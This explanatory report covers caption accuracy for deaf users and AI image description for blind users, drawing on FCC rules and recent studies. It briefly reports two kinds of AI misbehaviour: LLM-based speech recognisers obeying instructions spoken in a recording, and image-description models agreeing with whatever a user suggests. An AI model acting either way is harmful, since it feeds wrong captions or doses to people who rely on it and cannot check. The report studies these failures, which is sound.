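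The hardest question is where to set the minimum. The FCC asked whether to base it on what users need or on what companies currently achieve. MITRE's group agreed unanimously that the quality needed to make captioned calls equivalent to ordinary ones may not be achievable yet. A minimum based on users' needs could therefore fail every company, while one based on the current average would mainly fail the worst. Publishing each company's scores would not require setting a minimum, and it would give users a better basis than advertising for choosing a company.

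### What the payments reward

Until 2024, the fund paid the same rate for both kinds of captions, most recently $1.30 a minute. Several parties asked the FCC to settle quality standards before it changed the payments. The FCC replied that it did not need accuracy scores to see that it was overpaying for automatic captions, and in July 2024 it adopted separate rates.

The table compares the old rate with the new rates for their first year. The costs are averages of companies' figures for 2023 and 2024, and the cost of assisted captions is adjusted for inflation.

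| Per minute | Automatic | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $0.63 | $1.23 |
| Old payment | $1.30 | $1.30 |
| Left over | $0.67 | $0.07 |
| New payment, first year | $1.17 | $1.35 |
| Left over | $0.54 | $0.12 |

The old formula gave companies a strong reason to replace assistants with software, whether or not accuracy suffered. The new formula weakens that incentive but does not remove it. The rate for automatic captions fell to $0.95 a minute in July 2026, which would still leave companies 32 cents a minute above cost if their costs stayed the same.

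The FCC found that assistants captioned a larger share of minutes at companies that let customers choose than at companies that made the choice themselves. This fits the idea that companies favour the cheaper option, but customers who want an assistant may also seek out companies that offer one.

Companies could add poorly trained assistants just to collect the higher rate. To prevent this, the FCC pays the assisted rate only when an assistant works on one call at a time and actively produces or corrects the captions. Companies can also get a supplement for assistants who earn at least a set hourly wage, initially $17.20. The FCC may revise the rates if assistants add little accuracy, but it would need good accuracy scores to tell whether they do.

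Neither rate depends on how accurate the captions are. If errors make people repeat themselves, the call lasts longer and the company earns slightly more.

In May 2024, accessibility groups asked the FCC to let users switch to a human assistant at any point in a call. Some companies offer no assistants, and TLPC's *IP CTS Reply Comment* (2024) argues that the option of choosing another company doesn't help when captions fail mid-conversation. This argument is good only for failures that users can notice.

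### Speech recognition in other relay services

The FCC's proposals of January 2026 concern two other services. In IP Relay, a user with a hearing or speech disability types messages. Traditionally, an assistant reads them aloud to the other person and types the reply. In late 2024 the FCC certified two companies to do both the reading and the typing with software.

Automatic IP Relay makes reading back a little less reliable, because a deaf user who types "So the 30th?" cannot hear whether the synthetic voice says it clearly. The proposals include questions about whether every IP Relay service should have to offer a human assistant and how to measure the quality of both the captions and the synthetic speech. The public had until April 2026 to comment and until May to reply, according to the Federal Register (2026).

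Payment is a problem here too, because some apps offer both IP Relay and automatic telephone captions, and a company could earn more by billing ordinary captioning as IP Relay. When the FCC made the proposals, companies earned $2.197 a minute for IP Relay and $1.05 for automatic captions. The FCC asks whether companies should have to prove that the user's typed words were turned into speech.

The other service is video relay, in which an interpreter signs what the hearing person says. The FCC proposes adding automatic captions. A deaf user who reads English could then compare the signing with the captions. If the interpreter signs "13" and the caption shows "30", the user knows to ask which is right. The interpreter and the software could still make the same mistake when the line is bad.

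### Privacy and auditing

The simplest way to measure errors on real calls would be to record some of them and compare the speech with the captions. But federal law requires relay calls to be equivalent to ordinary telephone calls, and the FCC counts confidentiality as part of that equivalence. Hearing people do not have to let a company store their conversations to find out whether the line works, so requiring this of captioned telephone users would give them less privacy because of their disability.

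Secret test calls avoid the problem, because everyone speaking has agreed to take part. In 2021 the FCC suggested letting registered users place them without telling the company, with the fund paying for them as normal. This should stop companies from giving test calls special treatment. Secret testing is probably the best option available, but it can only estimate how often errors happen, not find them in a particular user's call.

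The FCC also suggested having users rate their calls, perhaps with one to five stars. This would protect privacy but, like complaints, would miss the errors that users do not notice.

Providers could also check calls while they are happening. CaptionCall's settlement requires that its new and renewed contracts with outside firms that supply assistants allow it to monitor calls remotely. A monitor who heard the speech and saw the captions could count errors and keep only the count. But a stranger would be listening to a private conversation, and even trained listeners miss errors in live speech. On automatically captioned calls, monitoring would also remove one privacy advantage of software, which is that nobody has to listen.

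The FCC could also allow recordings when both speakers agree. It already lets assistants for people with speech disabilities keep information from one call to the next if the user asks. A broader exception might need a change in the law, since Congress told the FCC to prohibit companies from keeping call content. People would be most likely to refuse to be recorded when talking to a doctor or a bank, where a wrong number in the captions could do the most harm.

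## Captions in meetings: marking doubtful words and correcting them live

A deaf engineer follows a planning meeting through automatic captions on a laptop. The manager says, "We can't ship on Friday," but the caption reads, "We can ship on Friday." Everyone else heard the manager and could correct the caption in a second if they were looking at it. Unlike a television viewer, the engineer could ask what the manager said, but has no reason to because the caption makes sense.

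The captioning software could mark the words it is least sure of, so that the engineer knows what to ask about, or someone who can hear could watch the captions and fix them. Marks take almost no effort to produce, but they have helped very little in tests so far. Live correction removes errors, but it takes so much attention that the corrector misses part of the meeting.

### Where a word's confidence score comes from

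Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, describe the usual method. A recogniser builds a sentence out of *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

confidence in a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

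If "can" scores 5, "can't" scores 4 and everything else scores far lower, the confidence in "can" is e^5 / (e^5 + e^4), or about 73 percent. "Can't" gets the other 27 percent, but the engineer sees only "can".

When a word consists of several tokens, its confidence score is often the average of their scores, which can hide doubt about one of them. If a recogniser writes "fifty" as "fif" and "ty", with 98 percent confidence in "fif" and 52 percent in "ty", the average is 75 percent. That looks fairly safe, although the choice between "fifty" and "fifteen" was nearly even.

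The recogniser gives no score to a word it leaves out. If the manager says, "We will not ship on Friday," and the caption drops "not", there is no word on the screen to mark as doubtful.

### Why recognisers are too sure of themselves

Confidence scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the recogniser is right. Most modern recognisers are "end-to-end": a single neural network converts sound directly to text. Jia and Van hamme note that the confidence scores from these networks are typically too high.

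Part of the reason is training, which rewards the network for giving the right token as much probability as possible and keeps widening the gaps between scores for examples the network already gets right. If the gap between "can" and "can't" grows from 1 to 3, confidence in "can" rises from 73 to 95 percent, even though the sound is no clearer. The network also predicts each token partly from the words before it, so a word that suits the sentence can get a high score even when the recording is poor.

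Some correct words get scores that are too low instead. Many recognisers track several candidate sentences and choose the one with the best total score. The winning sentence may contain a token that was only the second choice at its own step. Its confidence cannot be above 50 percent, because the first choice had at least as much, so a display may mark it as doubtful even though it is right.

Noise makes overconfidence worse. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) tested a version of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, on recorded sentences mixed with speech-like noise (*Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*). When the noise was 5 to 18 decibels louder than the speech, 11.1 percent of all tokens were wrong but had a confidence above 0.7. The figure was still 5 percent when the speech was 5 to 10 decibels louder than the noise.

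Engineers can correct the scores afterwards, most simply by dividing them all by a number called the temperature. With a temperature of 3, a gap of 3 shrinks back to 1, and 95 percent becomes 73. Huo and colleagues did this only for tokens that a small classifier flagged for likely overconfidence, and the 11.1 percent fell to 6.6. Jia and Van hamme trained a tiny extra network to predict whether each word was right. On recordings of dinner parties, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 10.8 percentage points to 3.4.

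Better calibration does not necessarily improve the marks, which depend on whether wrong words score lower than right ones. In the dinner party recordings, the fix made the percentages more accurate, but a randomly chosen correct word scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 83 percent of the time both before and after it.

The fix also depends on training with speech similar to what the system will caption. After training on audiobooks, Jia and Van hamme's network reduced the average gap on volunteers' recordings only from 23.8 points to 18.6. A company that tuned its display on clear presentations could not assume that the scores would be as reliable in a noisy meeting room.

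### What a threshold catches and misses

The software marks a word as doubtful when its confidence score falls below a threshold. A low threshold misses most errors, and a high one marks many correct words. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) looked for the best compromise in nine current recognisers, using 90 three-minute English recordings. Precision (the share of marked words that were wrong) ranged from 0.41 to 0.55, and recall (the share of wrong words that were marked) from 0.36 to 0.64. The table shows five of the nine recognisers.

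| Recogniser | Word error rate | Average confidence | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Whisper and Google had the same average confidence, although Google made three times as many errors. The engineer would therefore learn very little from a caption window that displayed "94 percent confident."

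These results also overstate how well marking doubtful words would work in live captions. The researchers used the correct text to pick the best threshold for each transcript, but a live display has to set its threshold before anyone knows where the errors are. For Whisper, the best threshold averaged 0.70 but varied widely between recordings.

An average recording had 466 words, so Whisper's error rate of 8 percent means about 37 errors. At its precision and recall, the display would mark about 42 words, of which about 20 would be real errors and 22 would be false alarms. It would leave 17 errors unmarked. A mark would appear every four seconds or so, and the engineer could not interrupt the meeting for each one.

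The display probably misses more than 17 errors. Omitted words count towards the word error rate, but Kuhn and colleagues had to leave them out when they calculated recall. The nine recognisers dropped about nine words per recording on average. If nine of Whisper's 37 errors were omissions, the display would catch only about 15 and miss 22.

The researchers then asked 36 hearing people to correct Whisper's German transcripts while the recording played once without stopping. Each person worked on one transcript with no marks, one with marks on about 4 percent of the words, and one with marks on 13 to 21 percent. Only about 6 percent of the words were wrong, so most of the marks in the most heavily marked transcripts must have been on correct words. People removed 47 percent of the errors without marks, 48 percent with a few marks and 45 percent with many. The differences were not statistically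 significant.

With the sparser marks, people were more likely to change a marked word than an unmarked one. Kuhn and colleagues take this as a sign that the marks drew attention, but marked words were also wrong more often, so people might have changed many of them anyway. Of the 16 participants who commented on the marks, ten found them irritating and seven said they had started to ignore them.

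These correctors could hear the speech, so the marks only had to show them where to listen, and the marks still did not help. A deaf reader who sees a word marked as doubtful has a harder job, because they must either guess what the speaker said or ask.

### Marked captions for deaf readers

In *Evaluating Alternatives for Better Deaf Accessibility to Selected Web-Based Multimedia*, which predates today's recognisers, Shiver and Wolfe (2015) showed simulated news videos to 95 deaf and hard-of-hearing people. The automatic captions got between 12 and 20 percent of the words wrong, and some used colour to show confidence. According to the abstract, the colours neither helped nor hurt. Afterwards, 68 participants disagreed that the colours had helped them understand, yet 73 said they would want such a feature.

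*Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition* (Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth, 2017) describes a test closer to a real meeting. The study used videos of one-on-one business meetings with captions in which 23.2 percent of the words were wrong. In a pilot, 21 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants compared 12 marking styles, such as bold, grey and smaller type. Another 107 people then compared plain captions with captions that showed uncertain words in italics, underlining or bold yellow.

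Participants liked the idea of marking doubtful words, but after trying it, 86.4 percent ranked the plain captions first. Their most common complaint was distraction, since they were already dividing their attention between the captions and the other person. They also thought the marked captions were less accurate, although all the versions had the same error rate.

That last result doesn't necessarily count against the marks. Nearly a quarter of the words were wrong, and the plain captions gave no sign of it, so readers who became more suspicious may have judged the captions more accurately. But they needed to doubt particular words, and preference ratings cannot show whether they did.

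Neither experiment tested whether marks prompt useful questions, which is the main thing they could do in a meeting. Participants watched videos, so they couldn't ask the speaker to repeat a word. A better test would have deaf people carry out a task with a hearing partner, with and without marks, and count how many errors they caught by asking. The results could well be better than these, though probably not if half the marks were on correct words.

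Marks can also mislead. *Contextual Pictograms for Repairing Multilingual ASR Errors* (2026) cites a dictation experiment in which shading doubtful words helped people find errors only when the confidence scores were accurate. People tended to trust the shading even when it was wrong. The engineer might therefore assume that an unmarked "can" had been checked.

People who cannot look at a screen need a warning they can hear. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) asked 48 people to dictate short sentences, listen once as a synthetic voice read back the transcript, and say whether it was right. When the recogniser was unsure, one version slowed the voice down and another played a beep first.

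| Playback | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% |
| Always slow | 76% |
| Slow when unsure | 85% |
| Beep when unsure | 79% |

Only the difference between slowing down when unsure and always slowing down was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that either warning works better than ordinary playback. All the participants were sighted, but Nowrin and Vertanen cite an earlier study in which blind people were not significantly better than sighted people at hearing such errors.

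These listeners had an advantage over the engineer because they knew what they had just said. Even so, they located only 49 percent of the errors and 2 percent of the words the recogniser had added. People warned to listen more carefully may still not hear what is wrong.

### People who correct captions live

*Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) describes an experiment on live correction with 75 hearing people, most of them computer science students. Sixty worked in groups of three, correcting automatic captions while a ten-minute science video played without pausing. The other 15 only watched the video.

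Every group improved the captions, cutting the word error rate from 9.3 to 6.2 percent on average. In the 1,381-word video, that is a drop from about 128 errors to 86. On average, a group of three fixed roughly four errors a minute and left two thirds of them uncorrected.

In the same researchers' study of marked words, people working alone seem to have fixed errors about as fast as the groups did. The comparison is rough because that study's recordings were different and much shorter, but it suggests that a second and third corrector may add less than one would hope. Some groups reported conflicts when two people tried to edit the same passage.

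Giving the correctors more time did not help either. In some groups, one person heard the sound immediately, another after 10 seconds and the third after 20, so that the later ones could catch what the others had missed. Their final error rate was 6.5 percent, against 6.2 percent for groups whose members all heard the sound at once, but the difference was not significant.

In a meeting, a 20-second delay would be worse than on television. By the time the engineer had read that the team could not ship on Friday, the others might have moved on to discussing who would tell the customer. The alternative is to show each caption immediately and correct it later, but then the reader sees any error first and has to notice the correction.

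Correcting captions also makes it hard to follow what anyone is saying. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, correctors averaged 44 and people who only watched averaged 13. On a quiz about the video, correctors averaged 4 right answers and watchers averaged 5.5. Thirty-three correctors said they could not follow the content at all. A participant who volunteers to fix the captions is therefore likely to miss part of the meeting, and Kuhn and colleagues recommend using people who have no other role in it.

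To find out how accurate captions need to be, the researchers also held focus groups with 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people, who watched parts of the same video with different caption error rates. They rated captions with error rates of 2 or 5 percent as significantly easier to understand than captions with 10 percent. The corrected captions had an error rate of 6.2 percent, which is between 5 and 10 percent. The focus groups would probably have found the corrected captions acceptable, but they did not rate them directly.

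Participants valued having a person involved, and one said, "Mistakes made by written interpreters are forgivable." This goodwill is a strong reason to use human correctors, but it may also lead to some over-reliance. Readers who know that someone is correcting the captions could easily assume that unchanged text is right, when the correctors have not got to it.

One clear advantage of correctors over confidence marks is that correctors can notice a missing word. A corrector who hears "not" but does not see it in the caption can type it in, whatever confidence scores the recogniser gave the rest of the sentence.

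### Corrections that teach the recogniser

The corrections in that experiment were used only to fix one transcript. *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2026) also used corrections to train the recogniser. The system captions the speech of deaf and hard-of-hearing people, whose pronunciation often differs from the speech used to train recognisers. A hearing partner corrects words in the live captions, or flags them in red if unsure. The speaker can accept the change, revise it or restore the original. GPT-4 then writes short phrases containing the corrected words, the speaker records them, and the recogniser trains on the recordings.

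Twelve deaf and hard-of-hearing people each read five scripts of about 600 words, and the speech recognition system was trained after each of the first four. The median word error rate fell from 49.5 to 34.5 percent, and the system made fewer errors at the end than at the start for all 12 speakers. It used a small version of Whisper so that each round of training took less than a minute. A larger model might well have started with fewer errors.

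Hearing partners made an average of 72 edits and flags per session, or about 18 per script. At the starting error rate, a script had nearly 300 errors. Even if each edit covered several words, the partners left most of the errors alone, so the lasting benefit came mainly from training the recogniser. But roughly one word in three was still wrong at the end, far too many for a listener to rely on the captions without also hearing the voice.

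Both sides had to work for the improvement. Speakers recorded a median of 42 or 43 phrases, or four to five minutes of speech, not counting time spent reviewing or repeating them. One speaker called it "kind of ... tiring" and was also reluctant to ask for help: "I don't want to burden colleagues or friends." Most of the hearing partners preferred to make the effort for people they knew well. People who meet every week have more reason to do so than people who meet once.

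Some speakers worried that a partner might change what they had meant to say. They can reject a correction, which deals with this if they notice the change. Here the deaf person is the speaker and can read the caption, so they can compare it with what they meant, which the engineer reading someone else's words cannot do.

### Showing speakers their own captions

The manager who said "We can't ship on Friday" is in the same position. If they saw the caption, they would know at once that it was wrong, without needing a confidence score or having to remember anyone else's words.

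Kang, Layton and colleagues (2024) tested this with 20 hearing people in *Towards Improving Real-Time Head-Worn Display Caption Mediated Conversations with Speaker Feedback*. Each participant pretended to renew a driving licence with a deaf clerk who relied on captions in smart glasses. A hearing researcher played the clerk and wrote down only what the captions showed. Participants did the task once without seeing the captions and once with the captions on a phone.

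When participants could see the captions, they corrected themselves about three more times per conversation, and the clerk had to ask for a repeat about two fewer times. The forms also contained fewer mistakes, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives an average drop of 1.15 mistakes, while the averages it reports, 3.6 and 1.5, differ by 2.1.

Conversations took about 30 seconds longer than the usual six and a half minutes or so, a small burden compared with providing three dedicated correctors. Participants also found the task more demanding, and some disliked looking at the phone instead of the clerk. Seven preferred not to see the captions, and 12 were willing to use them.

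Names, addresses and numbers are the easiest details to check on a screen, and the participants had them on a card. In an ordinary discussion, people are thinking about what to say next and may not read their own captions. Seita, Albusays and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral Changes in Speakers who are Automatically Captioned in Meetings*, studied how captions change the way hearing people speak to deaf colleagues. Speaking differently is less useful than correcting a wrong word, because captions of clearer speech may still contain errors that nobody notices.

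For a small meeting, putting the captions where the speaker can see them is probably the best thing to try first. The speaker can catch omissions as well as wrong words, and nobody has to give up following the discussion entirely. This works less well for a long presentation, because the speaker would have to stop for every error. A dedicated corrector makes more sense there.

### Text that nobody said

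Speech recognisers sometimes add words, or whole sentences, that nobody said. Researchers call this *hallucination*. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one result of a wider failure in which the sound no longer guides the text adequately. A recogniser predicts each token from the sound and the text so far. When the sound offers little guidance, as in a pause, the recogniser can keep adding plausible words based on the text so far.

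Sayed and colleagues looked for the point where a recogniser's transcript can lose its connection to the sound. They studied two recognisers whose *encoder*, the part that turns sound into a form the rest of the system can use, is a stack of processing blocks. Skipping a middle block barely changed the transcript, but skipping the last one changed it for nearly every recording. This suggests that a failure in the last block would do the most damage, but it doesn't show what triggers a failure in ordinary use.

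A 2024 study of Whisper by Koenecke and colleagues made the problem widely known. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that about 1 percent of the transcriptions in that study contained text with no basis in the recording. About 38 percent of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading, or nearly four per 1,000 transcriptions. Invented text was more common in recordings with long pauses, so people who speak haltingly may be at greater risk.

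Barański and colleagues later tested a newer version, Whisper large-v3, on sounds that contained no speech. It produced text for 40.3 percent of them, often stock phrases such as acknowledgments, subtitle credits or signs for applause. These phrases are usually harmless and easy to recognise. Because the test used sounds without speech, the figure doesn't measure how often a recogniser invents text during a conversation.

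Some newer recognisers use a large language model to write the text, so they can fail in other ways. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists four: translating speech instead of transcribing it, obeying an instruction in the recording, repeating a phrase over and over, and dropping most of the speech. If the manager said, "Translate that into French for the Paris office," such a system might show the engineer a sentence in French. The researchers deliberately collected failures to test a remedy, so their examples do not show how common these failures are.

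Earlier tests of methods for detecting invented text used recordings without speech or with artificial damage, but natural speech is the more important test. *HALAS* (2026) collects invented text that people identified in the output of seven current recognisers on real company earnings calls. It also tested existing detection methods on natural speech and found the problem challenging. Some of those methods need a correct transcript, so they can't be used during a live meeting.

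Confidence scores may not show that a sentence is invented, because each word can be highly likely given the invented words before it. Huo and colleagues were able to remove obvious inventions from their noise experiment by looking for low average confidence, a high estimated chance that nobody was speaking, and text whose compression ratio suggested a fault such as repetition. Another option is to compare several recognisers, since they may not produce the same invented sentence.

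People can more easily catch a caption that appears when nobody is speaking if they are in the meeting at the time. The engineer can see that nobody's lips are moving, and a hearing colleague knows that the room was silent. Someone who reads the transcript next week can't make either check and sees a complete sentence with a speaker's name beside it.

### What goes when the recording goes

Software can also transcribe doctor's appointments for the medical record. In an invented example, a doctor asks a patient about her medicines, and the patient spends ten seconds looking for a list in her bag. The recogniser fills the pause with "I stopped taking the blood thinner last week." The software puts this in the notes and deletes the recording. The doctor, who has seen 20 patients that day, reads the notes in the evening and signs them.

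A month later, another doctor reads that the patient has stopped her blood thinner and prescribes it again. The patient says she never stopped. With the recording, someone could play that part of the conversation and hear ten seconds of silence. Without it, there is only her word against a signed record, as with the witness whose "trueno" was recorded only as "thunder". The first doctor's signature makes the record look more reliable, but it may only show that the sentence seemed plausible to the doctor that evening.

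Deleting all the recordings also prevents the clinic from finding out how often its transcripts contain invented text. A random sample of 300 recordings would be enough for a useful check. If 1 percent of transcripts contained invented text, the chance of finding none in the sample would be only about 5 percent, so a clinic that checked all 300 carefully and found none could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1 percent. Without any recordings, it has to trust figures from someone else's patients, probably with a different version of the software.

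There are still strong reasons to delete recordings. A recording contains the patient's voice and everything the patient said, including what the doctor chose to leave out of the notes. Participants in Wu and Jain's study asked for secure storage and the right to delete their recordings, and one feared that someone might "copy my voice as an AI". The rules for captioned telephone calls also put privacy first.

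A sensible compromise would be to keep the recording until the patient has read the notes and had a week or two to object, and to keep a small sample of recordings for longer with patients' consent. Here the error came to light a month later, so this would have helped only if the patient had noticed the sentence when she read the notes. Patients are well placed to notice such errors because they know which medicines they take.

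When the software deletes a recording, it could keep a log of when somebody was speaking, without the words. The log would take up almost no space and reveal much less than the audio. It would show that the sentence about the blood thinner came from ten seconds of silence. It would not help with a "fifteen" that was transcribed as "fifty", because somebody was speaking at that moment.

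## How blind people check AI descriptions of images

A blind person who photographs a medicine bottle still has the bottle when the description arrives, so they can check the description by shaking the bottle, photographing it again or showing it to someone. A deaf person leaving a meeting can't go back to the speech in the same way, because it is gone.

Suppose a doctor raises a blind man's daily dose of a heart medicine from 100 mg to 200 mg. The man has an old bottle of 100 mg tablets and a new bottle of 200 mg tablets, and he can take either two old tablets or one new one. Both kinds of tablet are round and the same size. He photographs one bottle and asks an app for the strength. The printed strength is 200 mg, but the app answers "100 mg", so he is about to take two tablets, twice his dose.

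### What the apps get wrong

Microsoft's Seeing AI reads text aloud, identifies products by their barcodes and describes scenes. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people to sighted volunteers by live video, also has an AI tool called Be My AI, which describes a photo and then answers questions about it. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini do this too.

Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who regularly used AI tools that describe images, for *It's trained by non-disabled people*. To identify products, 77 percent used Be My AI, 70 percent used Seeing AI and 38 percent used ChatGPT. More than 45 percent said they would mostly rely on AI alone to read a medicine label, although several of the tools warn against it.

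Some descriptions include things that are not there. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in the autumn of 2023. One had tried Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it listed brands the bar did not sell. Other descriptions get a detail wrong. For one person in the survey, an app identified canned pears as canned peaches, to which her husband is very allergic.

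Survey respondents complained most often about accurate descriptions that left out something critical. One person wanted the colour of a lipstick and got everything on the packaging except the colour's name, but she at least knew what was missing. In *Beyond Being Accurate*, Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026) had ten blind and low-vision people work from spoken descriptions of 3D models, and found that they could not ask about features they did not know existed. If the medicine bottle has a sticker warning against grapefruit juice and the app leaves it out, the man has no reason to ask about it.

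### How much depends on the photo

Garg and colleagues also tested four AI models on 1,859 photos of products that blind people had taken. They used only photos in which they could identify the product themselves, and marked all 7,436 captions by hand. A caption counted as correct if it gave the right product, brand and variety (such as the flavour) and made up nothing major. The table shows the share of correct captions.

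| Model | Good photos (729) | Poor photos (1,130) | Poor photos with several faults (670) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

GPT-4.1 failed on 11 of the 729 good photos and 284 of the 1,130 poor ones. The poor photos were usually blurred, badly framed or rotated. Leaving out the brand counted as a failure, so not every failure was a false statement. The researchers chose clearly good and clearly poor photos, so results for ordinary photos may fall in between. Newer models may well do better, but blind users of any model have trouble telling whether a photo they have just taken is good or poor. Only six people in the survey were very or extremely confident that they would know why a photo was not good enough.

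One blurred photo showed a can of Great Value kidney beans. GPT-4.1 identified it correctly. Llama misidentified it as tomato soup, Molmo as turkey chili, and Gemini as Dole strawberries in syrup. Gemini's caption also gave the colour of the Dole logo, and a detail like that makes a wrong description more convincing.

Asking about a detail is riskier than asking for a general description. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues had 20 blind and low-vision people use a GPT-4o app modelled on Seeing AI for two weeks in late 2024, and checked its output against the photos. About 92 percent of the first descriptions contained nothing false. The researchers had limited these descriptions to one sentence and did not count omissions as errors, which made a high score easier to achieve.

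The participants then asked 549 questions that the photos could answer. The app answered 56.6 percent correctly, and 22.2 percent of its responses contained something false, rising to 34.6 percent for questions about text. These errors were subtle, such as a wrong cooking time or 100 mg instead of 200 mg. When the text was unreadable, the app tended to answer confidently anyway.

Round bottles add another difficulty. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an older test in which Seeing AI and a similar product, Orcam, read every word in printed material such as magazines but only 13 percent of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. In the newer product test, rounded labels alone made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's performance. But that test involved identifying products, which a model can often do from a large logo on the front of a can. The man needs a number in small print that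 may continue round the side.

### Touch, smell and what the person already knows

The easiest check is whether the answer makes sense. When an app reads out "dot corn" at the end of a web address, experienced users immediately understand it as "dot com". In another implausible answer, an app told a person interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues that their cat was a rattlesnake.

This check takes no time and reveals nothing to anyone, but it catches only unlikely answers. Another interviewee photographed a work document with the date "10/01", and Seeing AI gave the deadline as October 1st when it was January 10th. Knowledge can also cause false alarms. A teacher who had never come across a vending machine in a staff room doubted Be My AI when it described one there, but a colleague confirmed it.

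The man with the two bottles would notice, as one person in the survey did, if the app read out the name of a medicine he had never taken, but he would not notice if it wrongly read out "100 mg", because one of his bottles does contain 100 mg tablets.

Other senses are more useful when two things feel, sound or smell different. One interviewee could tell beans from corn by shaking the can. When an app described a packet as possibly an ice pop, another felt the cellophane and knew it was corn on the cob. An app confused garlic powder and turmeric for someone in the survey, and smelling the jar would quickly settle which it was. Smell would not distinguish canned pears from canned peaches until somebody opened the can, and a person with an allergy might not want to smell the open can.

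On the first day, the man could probably catch a mistake by the app by shaking the bottles, because the new one is full and the old one is partly empty. If the app calls the full one "100 mg", something is wrong. After two weeks both bottles would be partly empty and the check would no longer work. It would be safer for him to ask the pharmacist which bottle is new when he collects it and put a rubber band round it, so that he can tell the two apart without the app.

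### Taking another photo

A second photo can reveal errors that come from blur, glare or framing. In the product test, all four models failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in a blurred and sideways photo that cut off half of the "M". Three of the four identified it in another photo that was also blurred and sideways, but was taken from a very slightly different position and showed the whole "M".

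Photographing an item takes time. Most people in the survey said they needed two or three photos to get the information they wanted, and nearly half said the whole process took two to four minutes. At three minutes each, ten items a day would take half an hour. Some people also have a tremor or another disability that makes it hard to hold a camera steady.

The apps offer some help with aiming the camera. Seeing AI beeps as a barcode comes into view, and when it reads documents it announces which edges of the page it can detect. The user then has to work out which way to move and how far. One person compared the beeps to "a game of hot and cold". Be My AI comments on the quality of a photo, but only after it has been taken, and someone who has been blind since birth may not know how to fix bad lighting.

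If the man turns his bottle a little and the second answer is "200 mg", he knows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. If the second answer is also "100 mg", he will feel reassured, but the same fold in the label may have hidden the same digit both times. Retaking the photo also doesn't help with errors unrelated to the photo, such as a model's tendency to read dates in the wrong order.

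### Asking again and trying another app

A follow-up question takes a few seconds and can bring out a detail the first answer left out, but it is a poor test of whether the first answer was true. One participant in the diary study asked, "Is there any blue mold on the cheese?" The app replied that there was none, but a friend standing nearby could see some. In an interview, another person described asking Be My AI whether the "hiking pole" in a photo was a white cane, and it kept calling the object a hiking pole.

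The opposite can also happen, because such models often agree with whatever the user suggests. If the man asks, "Isn't it 200 mg?", a yes would be weak evidence. He would do better to ask for every word on the label, including the date the pharmacy filled the prescription. A date from last week would show that this was the new bottle. But the app could misread the date too, or refuse to read a label with his name on it. In the diary study, the app read one participant's letter in full, including details of his salary, but refused to read similar information for someone else.

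Trying a second app is a better test, because different models may make different mistakes. When Seeing AI and TapTapSee, another description app, disagreed about whether something was a clock or a hat, the user knew not to rely on either. Agreement between models is weaker evidence. GPT-4.1 identified a box of Sprite Zero in one badly framed photo as Dr Pepper, while the other three models identified it as Pepsi. A person who had tried only those three would have been confident in a wrong answer, and a tool that compares models automatically could make the same mistake.

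Using a second app also gives a second company a photo showing the man's name and medicine. Sometimes the second app cannot check the first one's description. One interviewee doubted Be My AI's description of the buttons on a grill but could not check it with Seeing AI, which is designed to read text, not symbols.

Some of the best second opinions came from outside image apps. After Be My AI read out the extension number on a teacher's office phone, the teacher dialled it to see whether the phone would ring. The call went to the school counsellor, so the number was wrong. This kind of test is less suitable for checking a medicine dose, because taking the wrong dose could cause harm.

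### Asking someone who can see

A sighted person can catch every kind of error in the bottle example, including the missing sticker, if they read the label carefully. A volunteer on a live video call can also give directions such as "turn it to the left", which are more helpful than a beep whose meaning the user has to guess. Such directions are important for medicines because a photo that an app cannot read may be useless to a person too. In a 2020 study by Davis and colleagues, which Garg and colleagues cite, only 46 percent of 265 photos that blind people took of medicine packaging were legible.

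Even so, more than half of the people in the survey said they rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person. Waiting for a volunteer takes time, trained agents cost money, and family members get tired of being asked. Privacy is another reason. When personal privacy mattered most, 56 percent said they would mostly use AI alone. One said, "If I ask a human, someone will know." But when thinking about what happens to their data, more people leaned towards a human, because a company may keep the photo, while a volunteer can tell only a limited number of people.

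People find ways to limit what they reveal. One interviewee had their father show them where to point the camera on a utility bill, so that an app could read the amount due without capturing the account number. The man could similarly cover his name with a thumb before showing the bottle to a volunteer, or he could call the pharmacy, but he can do neither at eleven at night with no phone signal. The pharmacy knows what it dispensed, but the pharmacist can't tell which bottle he is holding unless he can read out something that identifies it.

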